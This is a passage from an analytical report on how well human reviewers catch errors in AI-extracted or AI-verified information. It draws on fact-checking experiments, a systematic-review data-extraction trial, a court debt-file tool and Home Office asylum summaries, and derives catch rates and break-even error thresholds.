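Experience protected reviewers completely in the small aneurysm study and partly in the mammography experiment, but the practising doctors in the messaging study missed most of the errors. Schwartz and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from ordinary care. When software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a heart tracing, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in only about a quarter of cases, though one in ten cases still led to unnecessary drugs. A tracing is short, and doctors learn to read one in training, so checking it takes them little effort. This fits the cost-benefit account, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish it.

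None of these experiments tested extraction. The radiologists received advice on a difficult judgement, and even when the advice was correct, they gave a wrong grade about one time in five. Comparing an extracted date with a highlighted sentence is far easier. The 45.5% catch rate of the very experienced radiologists therefore probably understates how often reviewers can catch extraction errors once they have opened the right page, and it doesn't measure how often they would open it.

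The messaging study is closer to a reviewer's daily work of reading a machine's text, correcting it and moving on to the next item. But its physicians needed medical knowledge to recognise most of the errors, whereas a faithfulness check needs only the source. Its 33% isn't a usable estimate for extraction either, and the true rate could be higher or lower depending on whether reviewers look at the source.

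Expertise probably also works differently for extraction. A radiologist can form an opinion by looking at an image, but an experienced attorney has to open the page, just as a trainee does, to find out whether a stranger last paid a debt in April or December. The experienced attorney is more likely to notice an impossible value and to know that the account records at the back of the file might contradict the complaint. So experience may help more with omissions than with plausible false statements, but only if the attorney has time to check those records.

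## What reviewers are shown beside the extraction

Extracted answers usually come with something to check them against, such as a link to the whole document, a few relevant passages, a quotation, or a model's explanation of why the answer is right. Some tools add a verdict or a confidence score. Whether these aids give reviewers only evidence or also a conclusion has a large effect on how many errors they catch.

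### An article, three passages or an explanation

Irons and colleagues compared three of these aids in the experiment described earlier, where 30% of the answers were wrong on average. The 162 participants were members of the general public. One group could search the whole article as a PDF, and another could open only a language model's explanation. The third could open only three paragraphs, which a search program picked because their wording was closest to the question and the extracted answer.

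| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Catch rate, *c* (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct-acceptance rate, *k* (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The explanations cut the time per judgement by 45%, but the people who read them missed about 60% of the wrong answers. Someone who looked only at accuracy and speed would not see those misses and might well choose the explanations.

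Irons and colleagues show the catch rates only in a graph, but the averages they print are enough to work them out. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, accuracy is 0.7*k* + 0.3*c*. The share of answers accepted is 0.7*k* + 0.3(1 − *c*), because a reviewer who misses an error accepts it. Solving the two equations gives

*c* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

*k* = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4

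For the explanation group, *c* is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. The share of wrong answers may have differed slightly between groups, since it was 30% only on average and the researchers discarded some responses. If it was 28% or 32%, the derived rates would change by about two points at most. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups directly and found that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the others.

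The passages group had the highest catch rate but also rejected 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for the whole-article group and 2% for the explanations group. Signal-detection sensitivity was about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanations, and bias towards accepting answers was about 0.4, 0.1 and 1.2 respectively. On these figures, explanations mostly made people readier to accept answers and had little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The finding about ability is shaky, because when the acceptance rate for correct answers is near 100%, a small error in it changes the sensitivity a lot. If 28% of the answers were wrong, the explanations group's sensitivity would be about 1.6.

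Participants didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the passages. But the group shown explanations put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passages group. The AI and its share of errors were the same for all three groups. All three also rated their confidence at a little over 4 out of 5, including the group that missed the most errors.

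The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The 41% therefore describes people who relied on the model's justifications in the belief that they were independent checks. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, which probably raised the catch rate. The same model had answered all 15 questions correctly when the researchers first ran it, so it would probably have exposed many of the planted errors if they had asked it whether each answer was right.

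The risk that an explanation will mislead reviewers depends on how often the model that writes it makes the same mistakes as the model that did the extraction. If one model does both jobs, its explanations may well support its own errors.

### When the model gives a verdict

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) ten Wikipedia passages and a claim, and asked the neutral question of whether the claim was true. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five groups, then judged 20 claims each, and the kind of help varied by group. The claims were written to be hard to judge, and half were false. The study tested judgements of truth rather than faithfulness to a source, but the choice of aids was much the same as in a faithfulness check.

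People who read the explanations were right 74% of the time and people who read the passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claims. Readers spent 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and on those, people over-relied on its explanations and were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

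Readers spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. When they did overrule a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave details confirming both.

Jain and colleagues ran a larger experiment that separated the verdict from the other parts of an explanation. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each factual claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. They split the participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group did its own research online without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences with the lowest AI confidence, for which the AI's verdict was right only 60.5% of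 the time.

| Task | What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| | Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| AI-written sentences | No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
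| | The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (derived) |

The last figure follows from that group's 69.8% overall accuracy and its 86% accuracy on sentences the AI got right. Jain and colleagues report the unaided group's overall accuracy as 69.3% under a graph and 67.3% in the appendix. Only 67.3% fits the split in the table, since 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% is about 67.4%. The unaided group's accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong is 61.5% in the main text and 61.4% in the appendix, so the comparison that matters most here isn't in doubt.

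Of the nine displays, only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. This display helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Judging by the standard errors that Jain and colleagues report for other displays, though, a loss of about six points on the sentences the AI got wrong can't be ruled out. Adding the reasoning and the verdict lowered accuracy on those sentences by about 16 points, far more than chance would explain.

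Quotations may be safer to show reviewers than a verdict drawn from them, because someone who reads a quotation still has to decide what it means. Irons and colleagues point to older research on automation, in which machines that gathered information usually helped people, while machines that made the decision for them left them less able to notice errors.

Jain and colleagues offer a less comforting reason. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can rest on good quotations. So the experiment shows that people can do without a bad conclusion when the evidence beside it may be sound. It shows much less about what happens when the evidence itself is wrong, as when software quotes the wrong date from a debt file.

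Paying participants for accuracy didn't fix the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their judgements right. With the bonus, unaided participants' accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than the unaided group with the same bonus. A larger bonus did help in the maze experiments, perhaps because a route through a wall is plainly wrong once someone traces it, whereas a well-argued verdict may still convince a reader who is trying hard.

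### Both sides, or evidence with a verdict

One possible remedy is to have the model argue both for and against a claim. In the Wikipedia experiment, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, overall accuracy was about 69%, lower than with the passages alone. Jain and colleagues showed participants one AI output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below that of the unaided group. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and many participants may have given up on reading it.

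In earlier work, quotations that hired writers had chosen for two opposing answers did help judges. The difference may be that a model told to argue for a false claim will invent support for it. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, and it wrote that he did. When arguing the other side, it correctly wrote that he ranked fifth. A reader with both arguments and no source has to guess which ranking is correct. Asking software for quotations on each side, and checking that they exist, avoids this particular problem.

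Another remedy is to keep the verdict and show the evidence beside it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on answers that listed their sources. The Los Angeles court tool, which Worledge and colleagues tested with 66 law students, also pairs a recommendation with quotations. Si and colleagues showed people passages, ChatGPT's explanation, or both. On the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, accuracy was 54% with passages alone, 35% with explanations alone and 43% with both. The result for both did not differ significantly from either of the others.

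They conclude that the combination offers no benefit over passages alone, but 16 people in a group is too few to support so firm a conclusion. The figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 77% for the combination and 73% for passages, and an experiment this size could easily miss a real gain of four points. The results do suggest that showing people the evidence doesn't fully stop the verdict from swaying them. People took 2.7 minutes per claim with both aids, slightly longer than with the passages alone, so they don't seem to have skipped the passages.

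### Confidence scores and who should judge

Showing reviewers a low confidence score may not make them careful enough. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the scores that Jain and colleagues displayed never exceeded 62%, and participants were told to read them as roughly the chance that the AI was right. People who saw the score together with the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than the unaided group when the AI was wrong. Verbal hedges may work better than numerical scores. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", lowered people's trust in an AI and raised their accuracy.

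The score was more useful for deciding which sentences a person should judge. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and discarded the badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. They accepted the AI's answer if the score was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people.

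One study left 1,638 sentences to the AI and sent the 280 uncertain ones to people. Across all the sentences, the AI alone was right on 87.7% and the human majority on 80.6%. On the uncertain sentences, however, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority 71.3%, so sending these to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also had search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. That was 24 points better than the AI on those sentences, but they made up only about 15% of the total, so overall accuracy rose by about 3.5 points.

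It's a good result for a task on which people are worse than the AI overall. But the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. The method also depends on well-calibrated scores, which this system produced but others may not.

Routing leaves some errors unreviewed. The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, which leaves roughly 125 errors that no person would see. People got only about 43 of their sentences wrong, so three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences where the AI's confidence was fairly high. An extraction system that misses the same record on every run would also have high confidence, and routing would keep its omissions from the reviewer.

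### Practice changes the result

Another weakness of the comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% is that the two groups had different amounts of practice. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study. For the assisted votes, Jain and colleagues invited back everyone who had taken part, and they acknowledge that practice may have helped.

A third round of experiments suggests that it did. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences they reached 74.1%, when the unaided group in the second round had managed 67.3%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. With routing, the unaided majority reached 90.3% and the assisted majority 90.5%, so most of the two-point gain from assistance may really have been a gain from practice. (The researchers didn't follow a fixed set of people,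 so some of the improvement may have come from weaker participants dropping out.)

The fullest display, which showed reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, had become harmful, lowering accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. As people get better at a task, they make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and more right judgements that it can lead them to change.

The assistance did not save time either, since participants were slower with every display than the unaided group. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, passages saved time because they replaced a whole article. Here, participants had the passages in addition to any searching they chose to do.

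### What short passages leave out

These results favour showing reviewers passages rather than explanations. But a few paragraphs can leave out context the reviewer needs, and Irons and colleagues have some evidence on this. They divided their questions into simple ones, such as where the study took place, and ones with "synthesized" answers, such as the threats to the animal or the recommended actions, which drew on several parts of the article.

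On simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. On synthesised answers, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). The analysis was exploratory and included only nine synthesised questions, drawn from three articles.

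The passages group also accepted fewer synthesised answers than the group with the whole article. Irons and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that people rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. For example, the correct answer about threats to the capercaillie lists predators, changes in spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks. If three paragraphs confirm only two of those, a careful reviewer might mark the answer as wrong. In that case, missing context causes under-reliance, which wastes time and loses good data but doesn't let errors through.

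Omissions are more worrying than false statements because the search program used the words of the extracted answer to choose the passages, so it tended to find text resembling what the software had already produced. This helps reviewers catch a false statement: if the software extracts "Alberta" and none of the closest paragraphs mentions Alberta, the reviewer has good reason to be suspicious. But in the debt case, a search for a last payment on 4 December 2022 would probably bring up page 2 of the complaint ahead of the account records that contradict it. The 81% catch rate covers only false statements. Irons and colleagues also cite a study by Butcher and colleagues in which people worked faster from excerpts than from full texts but missed more of the key information.

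In the Wikipedia experiment, the search returned ten passages per claim, but for 18.5% of the claims these lacked at least one sentence needed to settle the matter. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 68% on those claims, compared with 80% on the rest. People's accuracy also fell in every group that had help, but not in the group that saw only the claims, so the drop isn't simply because these claims were harder. Reading the passages directly doesn't protect people from a bad search, because they lack the same evidence as the model. One participant found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the passages but still accepted the false claim that the band had gone on tour eleven times.

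Highlighting avoids part of this problem by leaving the whole text on the screen. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students answer questions about three legal complaints. The students were randomly assigned to see a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting in its text, both or neither. The highlighting was darker on words to which the model had given more weight when it wrote the summary.

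Students with highlighting alone finished in just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% faster than students with no AI, who took 22 minutes. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both aids seem to have been slower than those with only the highlighting, though the evidence for that is weak. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. In a parallel study with the same participants, highlighting didn't change how they divided their time between the sections of a complaint, so it doesn't seem to have drawn them away from the unshaded parts.

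That is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test the effect of extraction errors. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both rated as ready to publish (58 of a sample of 100), so participants had no bad summaries to catch. The summaries were also unlikely to help, because a single sentence about an alleged breach of contract can't answer a detailed question about the text. The researchers didn't deliberately choose questions about unshaded passages, so we don't know whether students would overlook a decisive sentence that the model had left unshaded.

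### Judging before seeing the answer

The order of information on the screen also matters. Designers can hide the software's answer until reviewers have committed to their own, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), this has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in tasks where people make one decision at a time.

Forcing techniques don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people the techniques are meant to help.

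Other versions let people see the output but make them engage with it before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of these with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A version built around the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task feel more demanding. But participants found a different version, built around "what if" questions, more helpful, so an organisation that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the less effective one.

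To judge an extraction before seeing the software's answer, a reviewer would normally have to read the whole document. A quicker method might be to show the reviewer the relevant passage with the extracted value hidden. The reviewer would type in the date of the last payment, for example, and the program would compare it with the extracted date. This would take a little longer than ticking a box, but the reviewer would have to read the passage and wouldn't be anchored by an earlier answer. None of these experiments tried this method. It also wouldn't help when the software had picked the wrong passage, since the reviewer and the program would take the same misleading date from it.

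## Trials in systematic reviews, courts and asylum offices

People who miss many of the errors in an extraction may still judge better with it than without it, because they also make mistakes when working alone. Two fairly good trials have compared aided and unaided people on real documents, one in systematic reviews and one with law students checking debt cases. The UK Home Office ran a weaker comparison with staff who decide asylum claims.

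### Filling in tables for systematic reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested AI-assisted data extraction in six reviews already under way, on subjects ranging from tobacco use in children to pain relief after chest surgery. For each study, people extracted the data in the usual way. Separately, a Claude model filled in the same table and a person checked it. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which table then compared the two.

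The trial covered 9,341 items from 63 studies. The totals below come from the published paper. The types of error and the times come from the slides *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025).

| | Model, then human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items right | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Data missed | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
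| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Major errors of any type | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values together made up 3.3% of items with each method. The AI-assisted tables were more accurate mainly because they omitted less data. The four types of error don't quite add up to the totals, so some errors are unclassified. Missing data was still the most common error in the AI-assisted tables, so the human checkers left many omissions uncorrected. They also left fabricated values in about 75 items, although these should be among the easier errors to find with the study open.

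Both methods had a positive predictive value of about 99%, but more than 1% of the filled-in values must have been wrong if 3.3% of all items contained a wrong value. The measure apparently counts a number copied from the wrong treatment group as a missed value rather than a wrong one.

The average study had 148 items. When the model extracted them and a person checked its work, about 13 were wrong, compared with 16 when people did all the work. Each method made about four major errors per study, which could lead to a false conclusion if left uncorrected. For someone who relies on the finished review, the similar number of major errors probably matters more than the two-percentage-point gain in accuracy.

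The gain is less certain than the published margin of error suggests. That margin, about 0.6 points either way, is what 9,341 independent items would give, but the items came from only 63 studies, and seven of those supplied 35% of them. One confusing study could therefore affect hundreds of answers. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy". The journal version concludes only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which fits the evidence better.

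The AI-assisted method was faster in five of the six reviews, but in the one on pain relief it took 85 minutes per study instead of 60. Gartlehner and colleagues say they found it hard to track time consistently.

The adjudicators checked the original study only for the 22.8% of items on which the two tables disagreed, so they missed any mistakes the tables shared, and the true error rates are probably somewhat higher than 9% and 11%. Still, the trial measured the error rate of people doing the same job, which tests of models alone usually don't. Gartlehner cites older studies that found higher human error rates, of 14% to 16% when two people extracted the data independently and 34% to 36% when one person did it alone, although those studies may have counted errors differently.

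The published results don't include the model's error rate before the human check, so we can't tell what share of its errors the checkers caught. Assuming the checkers introduced no errors of their own, they caught a quarter of the model's errors if it got 12% of items wrong, but 70% if it got 30% wrong. This difference matters when deciding how much to spend on checking.

Smaller studies also report large time savings. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the team's own system, TrialMind, which shows where in the source each value came from. Experts who used TrialMind extracted data 23.5% more accurately and in 63.4% less time than experts who worked alone. Because this was a pilot run by the system's developers, it is weaker evidence than Gartlehner's trial, and its gain in accuracy is so much larger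 that it needs independent confirmation.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction by the model with a human check took under 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. But the study measured how often the model agreed with people, so it can't show whether the assisted work was more accurate. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* (2026), reviewers who checked an extraction by GPT-5 made minor changes for 43 of 76 publications, mostly to standardise descriptions or calculate figures that the studies hadn't stated. The reviewers clearly did more than approve the model's output, but a count of corrections doesn't include the errors they missed.

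### A test of a newer model

The Claude models in Gartlehner's trial date from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The protocol was posted in June 2026 and contains no results yet.

The researchers plan to extract 70 items from each of 100 trials in children. On one team, one person will extract the data and another will check them. On the other, one person will prompt the model and another will check its output. A senior researcher who doesn't know which team produced which data will settle their disagreements. The researchers will also repeat some of the model's extractions after a week and again after a month to see whether its answers change.

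Each team has only one checker, so the results may reflect differences between people as much as differences between methods. If the person checking Claude's output is unusually careful, the AI-assisted method will look better than it is. As in Gartlehner's trial, nobody will look for errors in answers that the teams agree on.

The researchers will keep the model's answers from before the human check, which could fill the gap in Gartlehner's results. But they plan to examine those answers only where the teams' final data differ. When the checker corrects a mistake and the other team also has the right answer, the final data match, so the analysis would miss most of the successful corrections. Comparing the model's first answers with all of the final data would give a much better estimate of how often checkers catch the model's mistakes.

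### Law students reviewing debt cases

Worledge and colleagues tested people's judgements by randomly assigning 66 law students to review debt files with or without the Los Angeles court tool. The students first had 80 minutes of training that one of the court's research attorneys helped design. They then had up to ten minutes per file to decide whether each of seven legal requirements was satisfied. The website marked any requirement they hadn't decided by then as satisfied. Students with the tool also saw its recommendations and the supporting quotations.

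The answer key came from research assistants. Three of them reviewed each file independently, and the majority answer counted as correct.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. (The paper's abstract gives the gain in accuracy as 6.0%, which is the relative increase.) These figures imply that a student took about 49 seconds per requirement without the tool and 37 seconds with it. Students with the tool were also 2.2 points more confident on a 100-point scale, but this difference could be due to chance.

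| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment dated, proven and within four years | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
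| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | none present | none present |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | none present | none present |
| Judgment requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The first three columns show accuracy over 204 reviews in each group. The numbers of defects caught follow from the published detection rates. (Sixty-six students with 12 files each would have produced nearly 400 reviews per group. Worledge and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

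Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88.4% for the students alone, 92.7% for the AI alone and 93.7% for the two together. Most of the gain over the students alone therefore came from the AI. The students' checking added about one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues couldn't show that this was more than chance. A court still needs a person to make the decision, but these averages suggest that human review would not remove most of the software's errors.

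On the last requirement in the table, students and AI together did worse than the AI alone. The two-point gap is about four reviews out of 204, so it may be chance, but it means students overturned more correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

Yet this was also the requirement where the tool helped students catch the most additional defects. When a company asked for more than its complaint allowed, unaided students noticed 11 times out of 18 and aided students 17 times. Aided students also rejected slightly more valid requests, so their overall accuracy was only a point higher. The paper's text attributes the change in detection to one or two cases, but its table implies six reviews, some of which may have been of the same file.

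Elsewhere the tool helped mostly in the opposite way, by stopping students from rejecting valid claims. On the date of last payment, the published rates imply that unaided students rejected about 71 of 204 files, 42 of them wrongly, while aided students rejected 54, 23 of them wrongly. Across all seven requirements, the same calculation gives about 75 fewer wrong judgements with the tool, and in nearly 70 of those, the unaided students had wrongly rejected a valid item. They had presumably missed the supporting record among 55 pages, and the tool found it for the aided students.

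The trial is better evidence that the tool finds proof than that it prevents unjust judgments. Only 11 reviews involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment altogether. Unaided students rejected eight of them, and aided students rejected nine.

Unlike the students, the court tends to reject too few claims. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which it had granted a default judgment and found that 4% should have failed outright, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% needed corrections first. Software that finds supporting evidence is most useful to people who reject too many claims, as the students did. Court staff would need it to help them notice defects, and the trial has much less data on that.

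Aided students caught most of the AI's mistakes but sometimes relied on it too much. Across the requirements, aided students followed a wrong recommendation on a few files that unaided students had judged correctly. Different students reviewed the file in each condition, so some of these differences will be due to chance. It was more common for a correct recommendation to prevent a mistake.

Law students are a reasonable stand-in for the clerks who may take over this work, but the court's present staff have often handled hundreds of cases. The staff also average four minutes per case, compared with the students' limit of ten, and the court's procedure doesn't include the checklist that both groups in the trial used. With less time, unaided reviewers might miss more defects, which would make the tool more valuable, but aided reviewers might stop opening the quotations. A four-hour session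 can't show what happens after months of mostly correct recommendations, and Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

Before their majority vote set the answer key, the research assistants agreed with each other on the last-payment requirement only 88% of the time, which matches the aided students' accuracy on it. Some of the students' apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of an unclear file.

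### Summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a language model that summarises these transcripts for the officials who decide claims. It also covers a tool that searches the department's information on conditions in applicants' home countries.

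Technical specialists checked every interview summary before officials saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore gives an error rate for the software but doesn't show how officials respond to its errors.

Officials who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review normally takes about 72 minutes. That saving doesn't account for the specialists' work. If a wider rollout also needed someone to check each summary against a 50-page transcript first, the checking could use up much of the time saved.

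The groups weren't randomly assigned. The Home Office chose two offices because they were available, and officials logged their own times. In the first phase, 60 officials had the tool and 15 formed the comparison group.

Only 26 officials answered a survey after that phase, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. While 77% said that the summary helped them to understand a case quickly, only 42% thought that it contained the right amount of information. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If so, either the specialists' check missed errors or the caseworkers applied a stricter standard.

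In the Home Office evaluation, quality reviewers examined a sample of decisions made with the tool and a sample made without it, and upheld a similar proportion of each. The evaluation gives neither the sample sizes nor the proportions. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Even if reviewers had checked all of these and upheld about 90%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about seven percentage points. The evaluation could have missed a harmful effect of that size, so its statement that the tool "did not impact on decision quality" is too strong.

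The Home Office assessed over-reliance by interviewing 11 users. None felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but self-reports are a poor measure of reliance.

The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved. An official who doubts a sentence also has to search the whole transcript for its source.

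In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) states that officials must still read all the evidence. An official who does so may notice what the summary omits, but will have read the summary first. The rule protects applicants only to the extent that busy officials follow it, and the pilot didn't record how thoroughly officials read the transcripts.

The applicant could often spot a missing or distorted passage faster than anyone else. But according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, applicants don't see the tools' output and apparently aren't told that the department uses AI. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Open Rights Group, adds that nobody outside the department knows how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages or types of case. A tool that fails mainly on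 interviews in one language would be much more unfair than one that fails at random. Worledge and colleagues partly tested the court tool for uneven errors by changing the names in the files. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across the races and genders that the names suggested.

### Why aided reviewers can do better and still miss errors

The gains in the review and court trials are averages over all items, and in the court trial the machine was usually right. These gains can be consistent with the experiments in which doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in drafted messages and radiologists followed wrong suggestions, because those experiments mainly tested what people do when the machine is wrong.

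The accuracy formula from earlier shows how both results can hold. The court tool was wrong on about 7.3% of requirements, and students caught more than half of its mistakes. At a catch rate of 50%, they must have judged about 97% of the other requirements correctly to reach their overall accuracy of 93.7%. If they had caught only a third of the mistakes, as the doctors did, their accuracy would have been about 92.3%, nearly four points higher than without the tool. But if the tool had also been wrong 22% of the time, as the drafted messages were, their accuracy would have fallen to about 83%, below what they managed alone.

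The other half of the explanation is that people made many errors without help. Students got nearly 12% of requirements wrong, and people extracting data for systematic reviews got 11% of items wrong. Both jobs involve searching long documents for particular facts, and people tire or run out of time. An assistant that searches more thoroughly than they do can improve the result even if its users check its work imperfectly.

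Both tasks also consisted of small, specific questions that a reviewer could check against the source, and the court tool located the relevant passage. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find one. Their results fit this suggestion, since the four requirements on which students saved the most time all involved searching several pages for a specific fact. The radiologists had no comparably quick way to check an answer.

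A tool can improve judgement on average and still worsen it in particular cases, as happened in Skitka's flight simulator experiment. A court using the tool could make fewer mistakes overall but approve some claims that an unaided reviewer would have stopped. The trial had so few serious defects that nobody yet knows how often this would happen.

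## The error rates at which review stops paying

The Los Angeles court tool was wrong on about 7% of requirements, and the students who checked it raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point. If the tool had made fewer mistakes, their checking might have lowered accuracy overall, because they would have had fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to overturn by mistake. If it had made far more, the students might have judged more accurately without it. The accuracy formula gives the error rate at which each of these changes happens.

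### When checking beats accepting everything

Someone who accepts every extraction unread is right whenever the software is right, so their accuracy is 1 − *e*. (This assumes that following a right extraction leads to a right judgement, as it does in a faithfulness check.) A reviewer does better than that when

(1 − *e*)*k* + *ec* > 1 − *e*

which is the same as *ec* > (1 − *e*)(1 − *k*). The left side is the share of all items that the software got wrong and the reviewer judged correctly. The right side is the share that the software got right and the reviewer spoiled. Solving for *e* gives

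*e* > (1 − *k*) / (1 − *k* + *c*)

In the invented debt example, *k* was 90% and *c* was 60%, so the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The software's error rate was below that, at 10% of the files. The reviewer made 13 wrong judgements in 100, more than the 10 that would have resulted from accepting every date.

If a reviewer were equally accurate when the software was right and when it was wrong, *k* and *c* would be equal and the threshold would be the reviewer's error rate, so review would help whenever the reviewer made fewer mistakes than the software. Some experts come close to this. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, advanced radiology residents performed about as well with misleading AI output as with correct output, but misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents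 on malignant cases.

Most reviewers follow the software to some degree, which raises *k* and lowers *c*. The table applies the formula to rates derived from Irons and colleagues' experiment and to Dratsch and colleagues' figures for radiologists, which Sánchez reviews. Neither team calculated the last column, which is derived from published figures.

| Reviewers | *k* | *c* | Review beats accepting everything above |
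|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues: whole article | 91% | 74% | 11% errors |
| Irons and colleagues: three passages | 84% | 81% | 16% errors |
| Irons and colleagues: model's explanation | 98% | 41% | 4.5% errors |
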